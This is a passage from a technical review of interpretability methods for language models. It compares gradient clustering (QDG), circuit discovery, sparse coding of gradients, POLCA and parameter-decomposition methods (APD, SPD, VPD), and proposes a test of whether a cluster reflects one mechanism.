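The work on Haiku required a detailed study of one behaviour, and repeating that for 400 clusters isn't practical. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) instead tries to detect differences in mechanism automatically. It first shows that a circuit can perform well on a set of examples and still combine unrelated mechanisms.

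One of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two tasks. The first was addition. The second was entity binding, with prompts such as "The coin is in box A, the map is in box B. Box B contains the". They found a circuit for each task and another for an equal mixture of the two, each made of 5% of the model's connections, and then measured faithfulness on new examples:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
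|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit worked for the other task, so the tasks appear to rely on different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixture worked for both, but it was mostly the two single-task circuits joined together. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

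A faithful circuit therefore doesn't prove that a cluster has one mechanism. Testing the circuit on held-out samples won't reveal a mixture of mechanisms if the split is random, because both sets contain the same mixture. If half of a cluster were addition and half were entity binding, the mixed circuit would still average about 0.81 on new samples, which looks like a success.

Mechanisms can also differ within a task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on retrieving the eighth.

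One method for separating such cases estimates how much each connection contributes to the model's prediction on each example. It records which connections account for 99% of the total effect, compresses these records to 20 dimensions and clusters them with k-means. The method doesn't require labels showing which task each example came from.

On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, this produced seven clusters, each with examples from only one task. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, which models do by induction. The circuits for different variants of this task also worked on each other's variants in all nine comparisons, which suggests a single mechanism. So this kind of clustering can separate induction samples from others, which QDG struggled to do, perhaps because it records which connections matter but not which word the model is copying. But the other task used sentences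 about people giving things to each other, which are much easier to tell apart from repeated sequences than two arbitrary passages from The Pile would be from each other.

The method was less reliable on finer distinctions. In all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, it put the two variants mostly in different clusters. Circuits found on these clusters clearly separated the variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It also needs a matching prompt with a different answer for each example, which samples from ordinary text don't have. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which is a sensible way to treat QDG's clusters too.

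### Susceptibility clusters

The 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M are another set to compare with QDG's. They often group tokens by role instead of identity. Multiplication asterisks and emphasis asterisks are in different clusters, as are "00" at the end of a time and "00" in a hexadecimal number. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. For most clusters in a random sample of 30, the researchers judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the members. They knew the groups were real clusters, though, so their estimates may be too high.

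One of the 510 clusters, like QDG's cluster 100, contains line breaks in text with a limited line length. Another method found this group in an even smaller model, which is reassuring, but the two methods are not fully independent. Both use the loss on the answer token, so both may favour groups with the same answer. Gordon and colleagues also note that the two kinds of clustering would be formally related if the loss had no flat directions around the trained weights.

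They also compared their clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, meaning a feature that responded strongly to the cluster's answer tokens and weakly to those of other clusters. A feature that merely detects a particular symbol could pass this test, so a match shows that the model represents something the tokens have in common, but not that it predicts them all in the same way.

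A more informative test would be to run QDG, susceptibility clustering and circuit-based sorting on the same tokens in the same model, and to compare their groupings only on pairs of samples with the same answer. If the methods agreed on which commas belong together, a shared answer token could not explain the agreement, though similar surrounding text still might.

### A proposed test

The proposed test below would apply to any QDG cluster. Researchers should choose the clusters at random from all 400, since the published ones were selected for their clarity.

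1. Remove near-duplicates from the cluster and divide the rest into two halves, keeping samples from the same document together.
2. Find a circuit on one half, using the smallest one that reaches a faithfulness of 0.8 on those samples. Measure performance by the log-odds of the answer instead of the loss.
3. Measure the circuit's faithfulness on the other half.
4. Measure it on samples from outside the cluster that have the same answer and similar confidence, such as other commas for the cluster of commas after dates.
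5. Divide the whole cluster into subgroups according to which components affect each prediction. Find a circuit for part of each subgroup and test it on the rest of that subgroup and on the others. Do the same with random subgroups for comparison.

The average activations that replace the parts outside the circuit should come from ordinary text. Averages over a cluster of commas would already make a comma more likely, so even an empty circuit might predict the comma.

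| Faithfulness on the other half | On the same answer outside the cluster | Between subgroups | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The cluster isolates one mechanism |
| High | High | High | The mechanism extends beyond the cluster, or the circuit simply promotes the answer |
| High | Low | Low | The cluster combines several mechanisms |
| High | High | Low | QDG grouped several mechanisms by their answer |
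| Low | Either | Either | The samples have no common mechanism, or there are too few to find it |

Only the first row would support the claim that the cluster corresponds to one mechanism. For the second row, researchers could run the circuit on text where the full model doesn't predict a comma. If the circuit still predicted one, it would merely be promoting commas. When one subgroup's circuit works on another subgroup but not vice versa, the result should count as undecided, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may overlap.

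Low overlap between two circuits should not, by itself, count against a shared mechanism. Rai and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The typical overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that worked on each other's examples, only slightly higher than the 0.45 for pairs that failed on them. They also cite work by Chen and colleagues in which several circuits with little overlap could support the same task.

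The main practical obstacle is that clusters are small. An average QDG cluster has 25 samples, so each half would have 12 or 13. If faithfulness varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about 0.16, and only differences above about 0.3 would be convincing. With 100 samples in each group, the standard error would fall to about 0.06. Researchers could enlarge a cluster by searching more of The Pile for tokens whose gradients are close to the cluster's average.

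Steps 1 to 5 mainly test whether similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. To test the converse assumption, that a shared mechanism produces similar gradients, researchers could find a circuit on samples where Pythia copies surnames and measure it on samples where it copies variable names. If the circuit were faithful on both and specific to copying, but their gradients were nearly at right angles, this would be a direct counterexample. It would also quantify how poorly QDG handles induction.

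## Tokens that depend on several mechanisms

QDG assigns each token to exactly one cluster. This suits monogenic samples, which depend on a single quantum, but measurements by Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on more than one. They recorded the loss of seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens from the test portion of The Pile. As model size increased, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but more typically it improved at several.

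### Many small steps or a smooth slope

Most tokens may be polygenic, meaning that several quanta contribute to each prediction. Suppose a token starts with a loss of 6 bits and depends on three quanta, each of which makes the right answer four times as probable. The loss then falls to 4 bits, 2 bits and zero at the three model sizes where the quanta are acquired, so the loss curve has several discrete steps instead of one.

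The other explanation is that models improve gradually at most things, and that there is no need to assume quanta. The Pythia curves can't rule this out. Seven models leave only six gaps between sizes, so a token that gained a quantum in every gap would have the same curve as one that improved smoothly. A gradual improvement would also look like a jump if it fell within one gap, because neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average.

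Any falling curve can be written as a sum of enough small steps, so the polygenic explanation fits every token unless something limits how many quanta each token uses and when models acquire them. In the January 2026 essay on quanta, Michaud worried about adding "epicycles" to the theory, a reference to the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to keep their models in line with observations.

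Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics is a separate challenge to discreteness. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a test requires the whole answer to be correct, the average score is $p^{10}$. As models grow and $p$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.001 to 0.35, with most of the increase near the end.

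Scoring of this kind can't explain sudden drops in the loss on one token, because that loss varies continuously with the token's probability. Steady progress in the log-odds doesn't produce a plateau followed by a drop either. If $z$ is the log-odds of the right answer, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. As $z$ goes from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4, the loss goes from 4.02 nats to 2.13, 0.69, 0.13 and 0.02. It falls from the start and then levels off. A long plateau before the drop means that the log-odds barely moved at first. Tokens with a clear single drop are therefore evidence of sudden learning, provided that the drops are not noise.

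Noise is a serious concern, which Michaud's essay also raises, because each point on a curve comes from a single training run. Suppose that one token in a thousand is so sensitive to chance that each of seven models is equally likely to have a high or a low loss on it. Of the 128 possible patterns across the models, six have high losses up to some model size and low losses above it. About 470 of the 10 million tokens would then show a clean drop by chance, which is more than enough to supply striking examples.

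Training several models of each size with different random seeds would help, but averaging their losses could hide real jumps. In the parity experiments, scaling with network size was noisier than scaling with data, and Michaud and colleagues suspected that the random starting weights influenced which quanta a network learned. If models with one seed acquire a quantum at 300 million parameters and models with another seed acquire it at 800 million, the average loss falls in two stages. It would be better to compare the individual losses on one token across models of the same size. On a monogenic token, these losses should form two groups near the size where the quantum appears, one for models that have learned it and one for those that have not. If learning is smooth, they should form a single group.

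### Data with clusters and data without them

Whether learning is discrete may depend on the data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill models datasets with percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies how random links join points into clusters. All the clusters are small when links are rare, but once links are common enough, one cluster contains a large share of the points. Near the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law.

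Brill's model allows for two kinds of dataset. One consists of separate clusters with power-law sizes, which correspond to discrete subtasks like those in the theory of quanta. The other is mainly a single manifold, a smooth surface of fairly low dimension on which nearby points have similar answers. A network learns a manifold by approximating it more and more finely rather than by acquiring distinct skills.

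Both kinds of data lead to power-law scaling. For a manifold, the reason is that the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the manifold's dimension. With 100 times as much data, the distance shrinks by a factor of 10 in two dimensions but only 1.6 in ten dimensions. So we can't tell from a power law in the mean loss which kind of data a model learned from.

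If text is mostly clusters, there are definite groups for QDG to find. If it is mostly a manifold, QDG would cut a continuous range of cases into arbitrary pieces, and changing the number of clusters would only move the cuts. Text could also be a mixture of the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking skill looks discrete in its output, but the model represents the character count on a continuous curve. Brill tested the theory on regression models trained on simulated percolation data, so it is unclear which description suits language.

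### Splitting a gradient into parts

A method can allow several mechanisms per token without settling the dispute over discreteness. The simplest change to QDG would keep the per-token gradients and replace clustering with sparse coding, which describes each gradient as a sum of a few directions, often called atoms, from a learned list.

Suppose that a model has to continue a list after "III." with "IV". This might take two skills, counting and writing Roman numerals. Let the gradients for the skills point along $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and let the token's gradient be

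$$g = 0.8\,a + 0.6\,b = (0.8,\ 0.6)$$

which has length one. Its cosine is 0.8 with the counting direction and 0.6 with the Roman-numeral direction. If there are two clusters, centred on $a$ and $b$, k-means puts the token in the counting cluster and discards the other skill. The squared distance from $g$ to the centre is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$.

Sparse coding instead chooses coefficients $c_j$ for the atoms $d_j$ that minimise

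$$\frac12\Big\lVert g - \sum_j c_j d_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises the use of many atoms. With atoms $a$ and $b$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, subtracting 0.1 from the gradient's dot product with each atom gives coefficients of 0.7 and 0.5. The result therefore includes both skills, and the squared error is only 0.02.

Clustering could add a third cluster for tokens that need both skills, but this becomes unmanageable as the number of skills grows. With 20 skills there are 190 possible pairs, so covering every skill and every pair would take 210 clusters, while sparse coding would need 20 atoms.

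Sparse coding can merge separate skills into one atom. If the list has room for a third atom equal to $g$, using that atom alone gives a total objective of 0.095, compared with 0.13 for using $a$ and $b$. The method will therefore tend to use a single atom for "counting in Roman numerals" if such tokens are common enough. Two skills that always appear together would also end up as one atom. So the atoms depend on the size of the list and the mix of samples, much as QDG's clusters do.

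### Gradient Atoms

In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser applied sparse coding to the gradients of the 5,000 documents (instruction-response pairs) used to fine-tune Gemma-3 4B. For each of the 136 matrices added for fine-tuning, Rosser kept the gradient's components along 50 directions and rescaled them with EK-FAC to correct for curvature, which left 6,800 numbers per document. Rosser then normalised these vectors to length one and learned 500 atoms from them.

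With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the median atom applied to about 100 documents. If that is typical, each document used about ten atoms. At 0.01, the median atom applied to half the dataset and mixed unrelated patterns. At 1.0, every coefficient was zero, as expected from the formula above, because the dot product of two unit vectors can't exceed 1.

Rosser scored each atom's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Only five atoms scored above 0.5: short factual questions, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic, and classification into several categories. Another 38 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and Rosser regarded most of the remaining 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The coherent atoms grouped documents by task type, not subject. But the 50 most coherent atoms included three for grammar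 correction and five for writing code, so the method also split some skills.

Rosser then tested whether the atoms had a causal effect. An atom can be converted back into a change to the model's parameters, and adding or subtracting this change should make the atom's associated behaviour more or less common. For each of five atoms, Rosser tried five strengths in both directions on 100 questions and detected the behaviour with simple text patterns.

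| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is hard to explain unless the atom represents that behaviour. The decreases are weaker evidence, because damaging a model in almost any way could stop it from producing a particular format, and Rosser noted that the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths. Random parameter changes of the same size would be a useful comparison. The small increases could be chance, since each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points and the table reports the best of ten settings.

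Coherence did not predict the size of the effect. Bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five and the largest increase. So gradients that are only slightly similar can still share a useful direction, and a clustering method that relies on high similarity might miss it.

The experiment used whole documents, and a document's gradient combines those of all the tokens in its response. A document could therefore need ten atoms even if each token needed only one. Applying the same procedure to QDG's 10,000 tokens would test more directly whether single tokens need several atoms, and it would take little computation once the gradients were compressed.

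### Directions that rebuild each sample's gradient

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, came closer to QDG's setting with a method called L3D. It learns a set of directions in parameter space such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each sample's gradient. The training objective is the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert G - \hat G \rVert}{\lVert G \rVert}$$

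where $G$ is the true gradient and $\hat G$ is the version rebuilt from the strongest components, which were the top 10% across a batch in these experiments.

L3D takes the gradient of the difference between the model's output on a sample and its output on another sample chosen at random, rather than the gradient of the loss on the answer token. This could help with confident predictions. If $p$ is the model's output, $p'$ is the reference output and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\Vert\, p)$, the gradient with respect to the scores is $p - p'$. This gradient stays large when $p$ is close to certainty, whereas QDG's gradient shrinks to the remaining error. But two samples with the same confident prediction would still have a large gradient term in common, so clustering would probably still tend to group samples by answer.

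Chrisman and colleagues first tried L3D on toy networks with known parts. In one network, ten inputs each contributed to every output through a hidden layer of five units, so the ten computations had to share parameters. L3D found one direction for each input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. This supports the idea that gradients can separate skills whose parameters overlap.

Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of the small TinyStories-8M model into 100 directions. The error was 40%, so much of each gradient remained unexplained. Many directions seemed interpretable. In the strongest examples for one of them, the last word was always "Thank" and the model's top prediction was "you". For another, the text usually ended in a phrase such as "shook his" or "looked at each", and the prediction was "head" or "other". They cherry-picked these examples but judged that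 most of the full set was interpretable too. A shared predicted word could explain the "Thank" direction, but not the one that covers both "head" and "other".

### Following the loss along separate directions

A token that depends on two skills may improve at two different times during training, and its loss curve shows only the sum. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover the separate improvements. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in a token's loss among a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. If training moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the part of the change due to direction $b$ is approximately

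$$\langle b, \nabla_\theta \ell(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the component of the per-token gradient along $b$, and the second is the distance that training moved in that direction. POLCA therefore uses the same gradients as QDG, but at many points in training and one direction at a time.

Adding up these changes gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered the curves for each direction separately, so one token could belong to several clusters. Their algorithm could also leave out a token that fitted no cluster. They used the directions in which the average loss curved most sharply at successive points in training, and dropped any along which the loss rose overall.

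One test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer has its own position in the sum, and some digits also require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not separate the digits that require a carry from those that don't. The table shows the largest share of carries in any cluster.

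| What the researchers clustered | Largest share of carries |
|---|---|
| Loss curves | 0.514 |
| Changes in loss | 0.524 |
| Changes in loss due to single parameters | 0.792 |
| Changes in loss along POLCA's directions | 0.973 |

With random digits, a carry into the tens or hundreds column happens 45% to 50% of the time, so a share of 0.514 is close to what a random cluster would have. Choosing the best cluster favours methods that produce many clusters, and POLCA produces a new set for each direction. But the result doesn't depend entirely on that choice, since one of the clusters for the second direction alone had a share of 0.90.

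The carry in addition shows most clearly that giving a token several labels can reveal a skill that a single label hides. A tens digit that needs a carry also needs ordinary addition, and its loss curve mostly reflects when the model learned to add in that column.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that a simple grammatical label could describe. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the loss on these phrases moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar phrases in lists. The researchers refined the labels by hand, so the same questions about selection and coherence apply here as to QDG's clusters. Unlike the addition experiment, this one also has no list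 of true skills to check the clusters against.

They interpreted the clusters as evidence of many hidden breakthroughs in training. In the addition model, 35.5% of POLCA's clusters had their breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none for ordinary loss curves. But they defined a breakthrough as the moment when a curve's rate of change shifts most, and every curve has such a moment, even a smooth one. The figure therefore shows that some learning continued without being visible in the overall loss, but not that it was sudden.

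POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and the researchers tested it only on small models. They also consider the choice of directions an open question. Directions of high curvature may each combine several concepts, and real skills need not be perpendicular to one another.

### Decomposing the parameters themselves

Gradients are only indirect evidence of how a model makes its predictions. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing the trained parameters into components and finding which ones the model needs for each input. The model can need any number of components for an input, so polygenic tokens, which depend on several mechanisms, pose no difficulty.

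Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It writes the network's full parameter vector as a sum, $\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$, and trains the components $P_c$ with three objectives:

- Faithfulness: the components should add up to the original parameters.
- Minimality: for each input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
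- Simplicity: each component should involve as few layers and as few directions within each layer as possible.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It adds up the $k$ most influential components, runs the network with only those parameters, and trains the components so that the result matches the original output. A component can include weights from several layers, so a single component can represent a fact or skill that is spread across the network.

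Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One stored five features in two dimensions, another computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the third spread that computation over two layers. APD recovered the expected mechanisms with small errors. But each component takes as much memory as the whole network, which makes the method impractical for language models. The results also depend heavily on choosing the right $k$.

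#### Random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into subcomponents of the form $uv^\top$, the simplest kind of matrix, which take far less memory. It also replaces the fixed $k$ with a small trained network that gives each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

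$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same under this random removal while keeping the importances as low as possible.

Removing components at random is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant ones together. A method could pass the weaker test by inventing a separate component for every training example, tuned to produce the right output on that example alone. These components would reproduce the network's behaviour one at a time but reveal nothing about how the network works. Under random removal, the components for other examples would also be partly switched on and would spoil the output.

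SPD recovered the feature directions in the first toy network almost perfectly, with lengths within about 1% of the true ones, whereas APD's were about 10% too short. It also succeeded on two harder networks on which APD had failed. On the network with 50 neurons, APD had divided the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD put them in a single large component that the network always uses. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a poor value of $k$. Even in a toy network, the number of mechanisms a method finds can depend on its settings, just as the number QDG finds depends on the chosen number of clusters.

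#### A complete language model

The latest version, VPD, extends the approach to language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used it to decompose a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on part of The Pile and close in size to the Pythia model that QDG used. VPD adds an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to make them less likely to combine unrelated functions.

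VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents in the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, and an average token position used 205 of them, or only about nine per matrix. A single mechanism may need subcomponents from several matrices, so a token doesn't necessarily depend on 205 skills. Still, this description is very different from assigning each token to one cluster.

QDG could never isolate some of the subcomponents. Two of these, in the first of the model's middle layers, together direct attention to the preceding few tokens, and they are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues confirmed the role of one by removing it, which greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Since nearly every prediction uses this mechanism, it can't distinguish one cluster of tokens from another. The simple derivation of the scaling law also can't account for this mechanism, because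 the derivation assumes one quantum per token. If each token uses several parts, the use frequencies add up to the average number of parts per token instead of 1. For VPD's subcomponents, that average is 205.

Other subcomponents are narrower. One responds to the word "it", another to words such as "there" that often come before "is", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". In a test where a language model had to spot the one example that didn't belong, VPD's subcomponents did about as well as features from transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate MLP layers. The number of subcomponents in use also seems fairly stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use, by a stricter definition of use, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with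 dictionary size.

The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance at each position raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, removing unimportant subcomponents changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, but after 320 steps the change was 40 nats. Some parts that VPD labels unimportant therefore matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be neither possible nor desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they expect that much better robustness is achievable.

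VPD also does not count skills directly. Grouping subcomponents into full mechanisms takes another clustering step, which the researchers rarely used and had not tuned carefully. That step is based only on which subcomponents are important at the same position in the text. Induction uses different parts at different positions, so the step could miss the connection between them. An earlier study used parameter decomposition to identify induction heads in a toy transformer, so the difficulty lies in the grouping and may be fixable.

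### Combining parameter decomposition with QDG

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reconstructs the weights, while L3D reconstructs per-sample gradients. Researchers could also combine the two approaches. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) suggest expressing any gradient in terms of VPD's subcomponents to see what a training step strengthens or weakens. For a single token, this would replace QDG's input of 19 million unlabelled numbers with a list of parts whose roles are known.

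Researchers could run QDG on the model that VPD decomposed and compare each token's cluster with the subcomponents the token uses, excluding those that nearly all tokens use. If a cluster isolated one mechanism, its tokens should share most of their remaining subcomponents, and tokens outside the cluster with the same answer should not. A token that depends on several mechanisms should share subcomponents with several clusters, and these overlaps would show which skills QDG left out by assigning the token to only one cluster.
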